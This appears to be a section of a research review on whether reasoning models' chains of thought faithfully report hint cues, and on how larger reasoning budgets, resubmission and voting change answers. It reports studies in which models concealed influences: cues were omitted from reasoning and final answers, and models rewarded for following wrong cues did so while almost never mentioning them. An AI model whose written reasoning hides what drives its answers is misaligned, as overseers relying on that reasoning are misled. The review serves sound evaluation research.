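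In 2025, Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, with cues that pointed to either the right answer or a wrong one. On average, Claude mentioned the cues it had used 25% of the time, and R1 39%. For a more worrying group of cues, including one that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

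Reasoning that omitted the cue was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models also mentioned the cue less often on harder questions. They tend to write more about hard questions, so difficulty may explain part of the difference in length.

Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its reasoning and therefore mention the cues it used more often. The mention rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU questions and 20% on GPQA questions. In another experiment, models that earned rewards for following cues to wrong answers learned to do so more than 99% of the time. In most test settings, they mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time.

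Anthropic points out that none of the questions forced the models to reason in writing. A model can copy an answer from the prompt in a single pass, just as it can recall many MMLU answers before it starts reasoning. An influence that needs several steps to take effect might be harder to leave out of the written reasoning.

### Results on newer models

Young tested twelve open reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, using six kinds of cue that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the cued answer in 10,276 cases and mentioned the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied by cue. Models mentioned a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor cue 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5%.

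These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have improved. The same model, R1, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's test used more explicit cues and may have used broader judging criteria, and the available version of R1 may have changed between the two tests.

The choice of judge alone can change the results substantially. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compared the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a search for key phrases backed by a panel of three models. On the professor cue, the key-phrase method found a mention in 883 cases where Claude did not, and the reverse happened twice. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by the other. The two methods partly measure different things, since a key phrase shows only that the professor was mentioned,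 while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on him.

Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the cue. Suppose that 12% of a model's answers would change on a second attempt anyway, spread evenly over the three other options. Then 4% of all answers would change to the cued option by chance. In *Lie to Me*, between 20% and 45% of answers changed to the cued option, depending on the model, so at the lower end a fifth of those changes could be due to chance. In those cases the model would be right not to mention the cue. Young always took the most probable token, which removes most random variation, but any added sentence can change the answer when two options are almost equally probable. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the cued answer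 by chance.

All these rates concern the reasoning, which users may never see. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports that models mention cues less often in final responses than in their reasoning, and that they omit a bare assertion of the answer more often than false evidence for it. Young calls these omissions suppression, but a final response is usually a short summary, and a model may drop the cue along with most of its other reasoning.

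### Training for long reasoning and reasoning for longer

Models trained to reason at length seem to mention cues more often than ordinary models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) cites this finding, by Chua and Evans, as support for the view that more room produces fuller explanations. Anthropic found that the less faithful explanations were longer. Both findings can hold, because Chua and Evans compared models with different training, while Anthropic compared different pieces of reasoning by the same models. Training for long reasoning can change how long the text is, which considerations it includes, and how much the model's answer depends on it. Neither comparison shows what happens when the same model gets a larger budget for the same question.

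Reasoning length is also a poor predictor of mention rate across models. In Young's test, GPT-OSS-120B produced a median of 951 reasoning tokens and had the second-highest mention rate, 84.9%. OLMo-3-7B-Think produced the most, a median of 3,818, but had a mention rate of only 56.9%.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, came closer to testing the budget itself, by changing the reasoning-effort setting of individual models. Their cues indicated the user's preferences, for instance that the user was politically conservative. The cue was either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as a set of emails, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. The judge looked for more than a mention, since the reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer. With $F$ for the share of answers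 that followed the preference, and $V$ for the share of those whose reasoning recorded the decision, the share of unreported influence is

$$U = F(1 - V).$$

When GPT-OSS-120B went from medium to high effort, its reasoning became about six times longer and $U$ fell by 5 to 12 percentage points in all four arrangements of the cue. $F$ hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall came from $V$. The larger budget made the model report the preference more often, but the model followed it about as often as before.

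Other models didn't behave this way. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change in any of the four arrangements, and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, improved in only one. But their reasoning length grew by factors of at most 1.5 and 2.7, respectively, so a larger increase might have had more effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved mainly when the cue was in the user's message. At every effort setting, all the adjustable models were more likely to record the decision when the cue came from the user than from a tool.

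Even the GPT-OSS result may partly reflect errors by the judge, because, as Gema and colleagues note, a longer text contains more sentences that a judge could mistake for a statement of intent. One could check this by giving the judge short and long reasoning from runs without a cue and counting how often it reports a decision about a cue.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling every omission unfaithful. A transformer's computation is spread over many layers and positions, and a short written explanation has to compress it. The explanation may be incomplete because it omits a factor that mattered, but still be accurate about the factors it includes.

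Suppose the user who asked the model to choose between two phone plans had added that a friend recommends plan A. The model compares the monthly fees, answers A and doesn't mention the friend. Its explanation is incomplete if the comparison helped produce the answer, and unfaithful if the recommendation alone determined the answer. The hint test gives the same result in both cases.

To tell them apart, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many explanations for each question. They reasoned that if the model omits the cue because it is compressing, some other attempt should mention it, whereas if the explanations are truly unfaithful, further attempts shouldn't help. Let $n$ be the number of runs in which the answer moved to the cue, and $c$ the number of those that mention it. Then

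$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ runs, drawn without replacement, all come from the $n-c$ runs that omit the cue. With ten runs and two mentions,

$$\text{faithful@}1 = 1 - \tfrac{8}{10} = 0.20, \qquad \text{faithful@}5 = 1 - \tfrac{56}{252} \approx 0.78.$$

The main experiment sampled each question 128 times on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the ordinary hint test, which uses one explanation per question, at least 80% of cases counted as unfaithful. With the professor cue, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 at 16 attempts ($k = 16$), while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. More attempts made almost no difference when the cue was in the question's metadata or was a set of black squares marking an answer. Among larger models, Qwen3-32B improved with all three cues, but most with the professor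 cue, and Llama 3.3 70B improved mainly with the professor cue.

Zaman and Srivastava suggest in their abstract that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight token limits, but their experiment varied the number of parallel attempts rather than the length of each one. They avoided varying the length because a model may stop early whatever its limit, and forcing it to continue may produce unnatural text. Their result therefore gives no direct evidence about longer reasoning.

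### What the rise in faithful@k shows

Moving from $k$ to $k+1$ multiplies the fraction in the formula by

$$\frac{n-c-k}{n-k},$$

which is less than 1 whenever $c$ is above zero. The measure therefore rises with $k$ until it reaches 1, even if only one run in 128 mentions the cue, and whatever the reason for that mention. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a steady rise fits incomplete reporting but not faithfulness that occurs at random. By the formula, both would produce it.

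They also argue that random mentions should give similar growth for every kind of cue, while the observed curves differ sharply. But random mentions can produce such different curves if single runs mention some cues more often than others. If each run mentions the cue independently with probability $p$, the measure is about $1-(1-p)^k$. At $k = 16$, this gives 0.89 for $p = 0.13$ and 0.03 for $p = 0.002$, much like the contrast between Gemma's results for the professor cue and for the other cues.

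Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. Against manual labels, Zaman and Srivastava's judge had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so about two-thirds of the mentions it reported were wrong, and it missed about two-thirds of the real ones. If a judge wrongly reported a mention in 5% of runs, faithful@16 would be 0.56 even if no run contained a real mention. The nearly flat curves for metadata and black squares suggest that false reports were rarer than this for those cues, but they may not have been as rare for the professor cue.

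The shape of the curve depends on how mentions are distributed over questions. Suppose the model mentions the cue in a fifth of all runs. If it always mentions the cue on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest, the measure stays at 0.20 however many runs one draws. If it mentions the cue in a fifth of the runs on every question, the measure reaches 0.67 at $k = 5$. So, if the judge is right, Gemma's steep rise means that the model can mention the professor on most questions but usually doesn't.

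That doesn't help someone who reads only one explanation. In the example with ten runs, only two explanations mention the professor, so a reader would have to look at five to have a 78% chance of learning about the cue. A majority vote over the answers would discard the explanations.

To separate compression from chance mentions, an experimenter has to measure how often a model mentions a cue that had no influence. The experimenter could add a placebo, such as a remark that a Stanford professor wrote the question, and count how often the model claims that this affected its answer. The experimenter could then lengthen the individual runs. If the model leaves out the real cue for lack of room, the share of runs that mention it, $c/n$, should rise with length, and by more than the share that credit the placebo. Chance mentions would rise about equally for both cues.

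Another possible control is to ask the model directly whether it noticed any hints and whether they influenced it, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) does after each answer. If a model says yes after giving an explanation that omitted the hint, the information was still available to it. But the question is leading, so a yes would be weak evidence unless the model said no when there was no hint.

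Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that reasoning can carry a cue's influence without mentioning it. They took reasoning that a model had written under the cue, $c_h$, and put it after the original question $x$, which had no cue. With $c$ for the reasoning written without the cue, and $p_h$ for the probability of the cued answer, the indirect effect is the average of

$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

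For the professor cue, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning did influence the answer. Part of the effect could still come from copying, since Garcia found that small models often repeat whatever answer the text states last. Text can also influence the answer while misleading the reader about why the model wrote it. If the professor's remark led the model to slant its comparison of the options, and the slanted comparison produced the answer, the text was a real cause, but a reader would not learn from it that the model would have argued for a different option without the remark.

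### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts

Hint tests are artificial, since people seldom give a model the answer along with the question. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unreported influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. They made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. They counted an attribute as an unreported influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the two versions received different decisions.

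In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. Most effects in the study were about this size. Because some decisions also changed in the opposite direction, the test can show an influence across many applications but not which individual explanations omitted it.

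QwQ-32B, which was trained for long reasoning, had the same number of unreported influences on its loan decisions as its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This is only one pair of models on one task, but it suggests that the advantage Chua and Evans found for reasoning models with planted cues may not extend to influences that nobody has pointed out.

Reversed questions can also reveal unfaithful reasoning, without edited attributes. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 7,400 pairs of such questions, such as whether one city is larger than another and whether the second is larger than the first. They sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went in the direction the model favoured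 across that group of questions. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes 25 times out of 25 to a question comparing the release dates of two films, and 23 times out of 25 to the reverse. It gave one of the films different dates, which made its answers look consistent.

Among the main models, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from about 3% to nearly 20%, with R1 at 5.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, at 16.3%. The label "unfaithful" fits some pairs better than others. In 84% of the Claude pairs that the researchers read closely, the model gave the same reasoning for both questions but failed to reverse its final yes or no, which looks more like a slip than a hidden motive. The facts could also change without a hidden motive, because a differently worded question may lead a model to recall different ones. However, Arcuschin and colleagues report that probes could partly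 detect the preference for yes or no before the reasoning began.

In this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful more often with a larger budget. It was unfaithful on 3.2% of the pairs, or about 237, with 1,024 thinking tokens, and on 551 with 64,000. On some questions, the model said it lacked the information to answer when its budget was small, but kept going and made up reasons for a yes or a no when its budget was large. This can explain at most a third of the increase, because the model with the small budget declined to answer at least once in only 104 of the 551 pairs.

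## How do answers change when a model may reason for longer?

More reasoning usually improves a model's answers on tests of mathematics and science, at least up to a point. But a larger budget can also make answers worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself on more pairs of questions with 64,000 thinking tokens than with 1,024. The size of the change depends on how the experimenter enlarges the budget. Some methods add less reasoning than they appear to, and others add something besides reasoning, such as tools or hints about whether an answer was right.

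### Four ways to set the budget

The simplest way to make a model reason for longer is to raise the effort setting that many companies offer, with levels such as low, medium and high. The setting doesn't fix the number of tokens, and the same increase can lengthen one model's reasoning far more than another's, as it did in Gema and colleagues' hint tests.

An experimenter can also use the prompt to ask for reasoning of a certain length. Verma (2026) tried this in *Inference for Reasoning Models* with two Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

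| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Both models used more tokens than requested when the request was small and fewer when it was large. When asked for four times as many tokens, Qwen3-8B produced only 70% more, so we can't tell from the flat accuracy what effect four times as much reasoning would have.

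Truncation stops the model after a set number of tokens. If the model gets no chance to answer after the cut, the score can be meaningless. In one of Verma's runs, Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined, used them all on reasoning, and scored 8.4%. Forcing the model to answer after the cut avoids this problem, but the model still wrote its reasoning as if it had more room, and it might have chosen a shorter approach if it had known about the limit from the start.

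The fourth method is forced continuation, also known as budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software adds a word such as "Wait" to make it continue. The reasoning therefore always extends past the point where the model would have stopped, but it also contains a word that the model did not generate.

### Helpful and harmful flips

Let $\text{Acc}(t)$ be a model's accuracy with a budget of $t$ tokens. The marginal utility of a further $\Delta t$ tokens is

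$$\text{MU}(t) = \text{Acc}(t + \Delta t) - \text{Acc}(t).$$

A positive flip is a change from a wrong answer to the right one, and a negative flip is a change from the right answer to a wrong one. If $P$ positive and $N$ negative flips occur among $n$ questions, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{P - N}{n}.$$

This also holds over many steps, because the two flips cancel when an answer goes from right to wrong and back.

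Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right on both budgets, with ten answers flipping from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The marginal utility is zero, but at least a fifth of the answers differ, and more do if some wrong answers changed to other wrong answers. The budget gap, measured as the total variation distance averaged over questions, is at least as large as the change in accuracy and may be much larger.

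### From 500 to 16,000 tokens

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured marginal utility and flips for two open 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. They raised the reasoning budget in steps of 500 tokens. When a model tried to stop early, they added "Wait", and when it reached the limit, they ended its reasoning. The main test was 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

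| Budget in tokens | R1-32B accuracy | s1-32B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Two-thirds of R1-32B's improvement came within the first 4,000 tokens. The best token budget also depended on the difficulty of the problem. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

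Zhou and colleagues counted all the flips from each token budget up to 16,000 tokens. Negative flips overtook positive ones at about 7,000 tokens for R1-32B on AIME, and at about 5,000 for s1-32B. R1-32B had 60 negative and 55 positive flips from 7,000 tokens onwards, and 79 negative and 24 positive from 12,000 onwards.

These counts cannot be right as described. A net loss of 55 answers on 60 problems would lower accuracy by 92 points, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. From 1,000 tokens onward, the reported flips imply a gain of 111 correct answers on the same 60 problems. The crossover at 7,000 tokens also conflicts with the reported accuracy, which was higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000.

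Even the fall of 0.9 points is puzzling, because Zhou and colleagues describe deterministic sampling, and with one such run per problem, accuracy on 60 problems can only change in steps of 1.7 points. Their confidence interval excludes zero, but a drop of about half a problem is very weak evidence that more reasoning did harm.

The results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, are more coherent. R1-32B scored 41.4% with 2,000 tokens, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. The final drop is about five questions, which could be chance. Overall, there is good evidence of diminishing returns but much weaker evidence that accuracy eventually declines.

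### Does forcing the model to continue cause the harm?

The inserted word "Wait" may suggest to the model that it has made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues read 80 of R1-32B's negative flips and judged that in 54 the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one of these, the model counted 220 arrangements at 4,000 tokens, later decided that it had overcounted, and changed its answer to 198. In 16 of the other flips, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining ten, the text deteriorated, for instance by repeating the same equations. We would expect the 54 reconsiderations if "Wait" caused the doubt, but a model might also reject a correct answer unprompted.

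To check, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 runs in which R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without forcing. Accuracy fell from 52.1% in runs of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens to 47.3% in runs of 12,000 to 16,000, about as much as with forcing. But these runs were on different problems, and models write more on harder problems, so longer runs would be less accurate even if the extra tokens did no harm. A better check would make the model answer at several points in the same unforced run, which holds the problem constant. Scalena and colleagues did this with other models and found that the answer almost never changed after the commitment boundary, which suggests that forcing causes at least some of the negative flips.

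Models sometimes abandon a correct solution when they continue reasoning. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to AIME problems, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning, followed by the word "Alternatively". A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning still reached the right answer 94.8% of the time, but Qwen3-8B did so only 71.4% of the time, after writing nearly 8,000 more tokens. The experiment didn't include a comparison with a neutral word, so it is unclear how much "Alternatively" contributed to the errors.

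In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) forced three small models to reason for up to 24,000 tokens and found no steady decline in accuracy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% with a minimum of 6,000 tokens, 53.3% with 10,000, 73.3% with 20,000 and 66.7% with 24,000. Each score has a standard error of about nine points, so these differences are weak evidence that longer reasoning changed accuracy. A Llama-based model's drop from 53.3% at 10,000 tokens to 40.0% at 24,000, a loss of four problems, is also weak evidence.

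Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when performance gets worse as the budget grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and others, 2025) as evidence that longer runs can hurt performance. According to Zhou and colleagues, Wu and others found in 2025 that accuracy rises and then falls as the chain of thought gets longer, and Ghosal and others questioned whether longer thinking always helps and proposed parallel attempts instead.

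"Overthinking" is a broader term that can mean either that extra reasoning does harm or that it is wasted. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) defines it as continuing to reason after the marginal return drops below a chosen threshold. By that definition, a model overthinks if it finds the right answer and then uses 2,000 more tokens to confirm it, even though its budget gap over those tokens is zero.

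### Which tasks benefit from more effort?

Effort settings avoid the inserted "Wait", and Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, compared them on an unusually large scale. They tested 11 models at several effort levels, 35 combinations in all, on 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. For each combination, they estimated an ability $\theta$ from a model in which the score on problem $j$, on a logarithmic scale, is

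$$a_j(\theta - b_j)$$

plus a correction for the judge's leniency and random error. Here $b_j$ is the problem's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates strong from weak models. If $a_j$ is 1 and the expected score is 0.50, raising $\theta$ by 0.9 brings it to about 0.71.

Going from low to high effort raised $\theta$ by 0.92 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.74 for GPT 5.4 Mini and 0.62 for GPT 5.4, gains comparable to switching to a better model. Going from high to the maximum setting raised it by only 0.012 for GPT 5.4 Pro, well within the margin of error.

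The gains also varied by type of task. From low to medium effort, the average gain was 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems, 0.37 on quantitative ones and 0.17 on problems that mainly require following constraints. From medium to high, the gain was largest on logical reasoning, at 0.26, and only 0.12 to 0.13 on spatial problems and world knowledge.

Patel and colleagues also found a decline unrelated to reasoning. At the maximum setting, 2.3% of GPT 5.4's responses failed, and its raw average was lower than at high effort. When they treated the failures as missing data instead of wrong answers, the maximum setting had the higher average. Such failures are more common on long runs, so they can easily look like inverse scaling.

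Zhang and colleagues compared answers with and without thinking on easier tasks. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking raised accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on first-grade arithmetic problems and from 74.8% to 91.5% on GSM8K. On date calculations, it changed accuracy by less than four points at the easiest level but raised it from 8.7% to 45.4% at the hardest. The largest gain in this comparison was on the hardest tasks, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking is useful only in a narrow middle range of difficulty. Thinking changed many of the model's answers on these tasks, but more than half were still wrong.

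Thinking made little difference to factual recall at any level of difficulty. This fits the evidence that large models often compute answers to factual questions before they start writing.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The largest budgets come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. McFadyen and colleagues at the institute and two universities combined seven tests and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, took five of the tests:

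- FrontierMath, with 12 problems in expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 100 expert questions from many fields
- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks for a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 software engineering tasks
- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations, scored against criteria written by doctors

The other two are tests of hacking skill, and the institute had already collected data for both. Ten models tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. Five models tried The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps.

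Each run had a cap of 5 million to 100 million tokens, and software summarised the earlier work when the context grew too long. The model could make up to 999 submissions, revising its answer or trying something else after each one. In one condition, it learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it also learned whether the answer was right (or its score, on HealthBench), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The hacking tests used only the second condition. A run also ended if another model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

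The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, when the budget is raised from the largest that evaluators typically use to the cap. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

| Test | Typical budget | Cap | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | At the cap |
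|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.4 | 11.9 | Two oldest models flat, newer ones mostly rising |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5M | 8.3 | 15.5 | Five of six flat without feedback, four of six with it |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 1.2 | All six rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.1 | 0.5 | All six flat, already by 16,000 |
| Capture the flag | – | 50M | – | – | All ten rising |
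| The Last Ones | – | 100M | – | – | Three of five rising |

The gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different factors. Scores on TerminalBench rose little, but its budget grew by only a third. Dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of its budget's growth factor gives about 12 points per tenfold increase for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for HLE, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. Extra tokens therefore seem to help more on TerminalBench than on HLE. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

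These curves can only rise, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for a task as soon as any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models kept their correct answers. The main results show which answers a model can find within a budget, but the budget gap is about the answer it ends with.

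### Thought, tools, resubmission and feedback

None of these gains came from longer uninterrupted reasoning, because McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call to the model, whatever the total budget. A larger budget allowed more calls, and therefore more tool use, submissions and feedback. The budget also covered text that the model read, so a budget of 10 million tokens allowed fewer than 10 million tokens of reasoning.

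Resubmission helped on all five main tests. Averaged over both conditions, the best cumulative score was higher than the first-submission score by 17.3 points on HLE, a little over 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, most of this gain must have come within the typical budget, since the score hardly rose afterwards. The same is probably true of HealthBench, although the resubmission analysis there only counted whether an answer was above or below the median score, which can exaggerate small improvements.

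On FrontierMath, the score rose by 11.7 points beyond 1 million tokens, but resubmission added only 6.4 points over the entire run. So at least five points came from runs that used more than a million tokens before a correct first submission. This is the clearest sign that extended work changed the model's answers, but the model could run code throughout, and without a tool-free comparison we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reasoning itself.

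Models had no tools on HLE, and a model that had used more than 64,000 tokens had probably already submitted an answer. Submitting more answers can therefore explain most or all of its gain.

Feedback mattered most on HLE, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, and on the other three tests the effect of feedback was not statistically significant. Being told that an answer is wrong gives the model new information and a reason to keep searching. Without feedback, 98% of HLE runs ended because the model began to repeat itself. The 9.3-point gain is a better measure of what a model would conclude by reasoning alone, but even that gain includes correct answers that the model later abandoned.

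McFadyen and colleagues also estimated how scores would change if the same total budget were split among ten separate runs and a problem counted as solved when any run was correct. The score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on HLE, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, because each run needs a large budget to make progress on FrontierMath problems.

### Do fixed budgets understate newer models more?

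A fixed token budget can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. A test that stopped at 1 million tokens would therefore show a smaller difference between the generations than one that stopped at 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks in at least two independent runs, and that newer models were more consistent on the tasks they could solve in every test analysed except HealthBench.

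The pattern is not universal. In four of six tests, newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, which lets them do more with a small budget. On HLE and TerminalBench, they tended to gain less from resubmission because they more often got the answer right the first time. On The Last Ones, the newest model, Mythos Preview, and the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had both levelled off by the cap, Mythos Preview at a high score and Sonnet 4.5 at a low one. The newer models may also have seen some of FrontierMath's public problems during training, which is another possible explanation for the result on that test.

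### When is a short-budget answer a good guide?

A model's answer under a short token budget is a very good guide to its answer under a longer one if the short budget didn't constrain it. Verma raised the limit on Qwen3-8B's GSM8K solutions from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and only 7 of 1,319 answers changed. The average solution was about 290 tokens long under either limit, so most runs didn't need the extra tokens. A limit of 256 tokens cut off more than half of the solutions, and on a sample of 512 problems, the answers matched those under the 1,024 limit only 57% of the time. Checking whether the model stopped by itself is therefore useful, but a model that did may still change its answer if something makes it continue, as Qwen3-8B's behaviour after "Alternatively" shows.

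On hard math problems, a model's answer partway through its reasoning moderately predicts whether its final answer will be correct. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 runs per AIME problem from the 7-billion-parameter model and forced an answer after the first step, defined as everything before the first "Alternatively". They excluded problems that the model always or never solved, leaving 38. The correctness of the early and final answers had a correlation of 0.60, and final accuracy was 40 points lower when the early answer was wrong. Some of this could arise because both answers are more often right on easy problems, but the difference was still between 33 and 43 points among problems of similar difficulty. Comparing only correctness understates how often answers change, because the model can switch from one wrong answer to another.

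Short answers should hold up well for factual recall, simple arithmetic and anything else that the model gets right without reasoning. They are a poor guide to the model's longer-budget answers when a question needs many dependent steps. R1-32B's accuracy on AIME rose by 27.6 points between 500 and 12,000 tokens, so its average budget gap there was at least 0.28, if those accuracy figures are sound. With a larger budget, agents that run code or learn whether their answers are right also get information they didn't have when they first answered.

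## Do longer and repeated attempts settle on one answer?

An operator can use a million tokens on one very long run or a thousand short ones, and the two may lead to different answers. So "what the model would answer with unlimited compute" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to divide the compute into runs and combine their answers.

Suppose that single runs on some question give a wrong answer A with probability 0.40, the right answer B with probability 0.35, and another wrong answer C with probability 0.25. The runs are independent, and each has the same reasoning budget. One run is right 35% of the time. If the operator samples without limit and takes the most frequent answer, the result is always A. Yet the probability that at least one of ten runs is right is

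$$1 - 0.65^{10} = 0.987.$$

So the same model on the same question succeeds 35%, 0% or 98.7% of the time, depending on what counts as its answer.

### Votes, pass@k and verifiers

A majority vote takes the most frequent answer over $N$ runs. As $N$ grows, the share of runs ending in answer $a$ approaches $p(a \mid q, b)$, so the vote settles on the answer that is most probable in a single run, unless two are exactly tied for most probable. Voting doesn't require knowing the right answer, but software must be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. In the limit, the vote is right only if the right answer is more common than each wrong one, which is often the case. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method as self-consistency, raised accuracy on GSM8K from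 56.5% with one run to 74.4% with 40.

The vote can take many runs to settle. In the example, B still gets more votes than A about 26% of the time with 100 runs, and about 3% of the time with 1,000. When the two leading answers are this close, a vote over five or twenty runs is a poor guide to the answer that would win with unlimited runs.

The answer that repeated voting settles on also depends on the budget of each run. In the two-answer example used earlier to define the budget gap, the model answered A with probability 0.6 on a short budget and 0.2 on a long one. With unlimited runs, a majority vote always gives A if the runs are short and B if they are long. The budget gap is 0.4 between single runs but 1 between the two votes.

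Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs is right. If each run is right with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers usually estimate it from a larger set of runs, using the formula that Zaman and Srivastava adapted for faithful@k but counting right answers instead of mentions of the cue. Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the right answer, but the model itself may have no way of telling which answer to give.

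A verifier is anything that checks candidate answers, such as a set of software tests, a proof checker or another language model. With a perfect verifier, the operator gets a right answer whenever any of the k runs produces one, so the success rate equals pass@k. The AI Security Institute's feedback condition worked this way on most of its tests.

An imperfect verifier has a lower ceiling. Suppose it accepts B 90% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time, with independent errors on every run. Then 31.5% of runs produce an accepted B and 6.5% an accepted wrong answer. If the operator takes the first accepted answer, it is right with probability

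$$\frac{0.315}{0.315+0.065} = 0.83,$$

and a larger supply of runs doesn't improve this. Taking a vote among the accepted answers does, because B now outnumbers A by 0.315 to 0.040. The filtered vote settles on B whenever the verifier's acceptance rate for A is less than 0.875 times its rate for B, so even a rather weak verifier can reverse the result.

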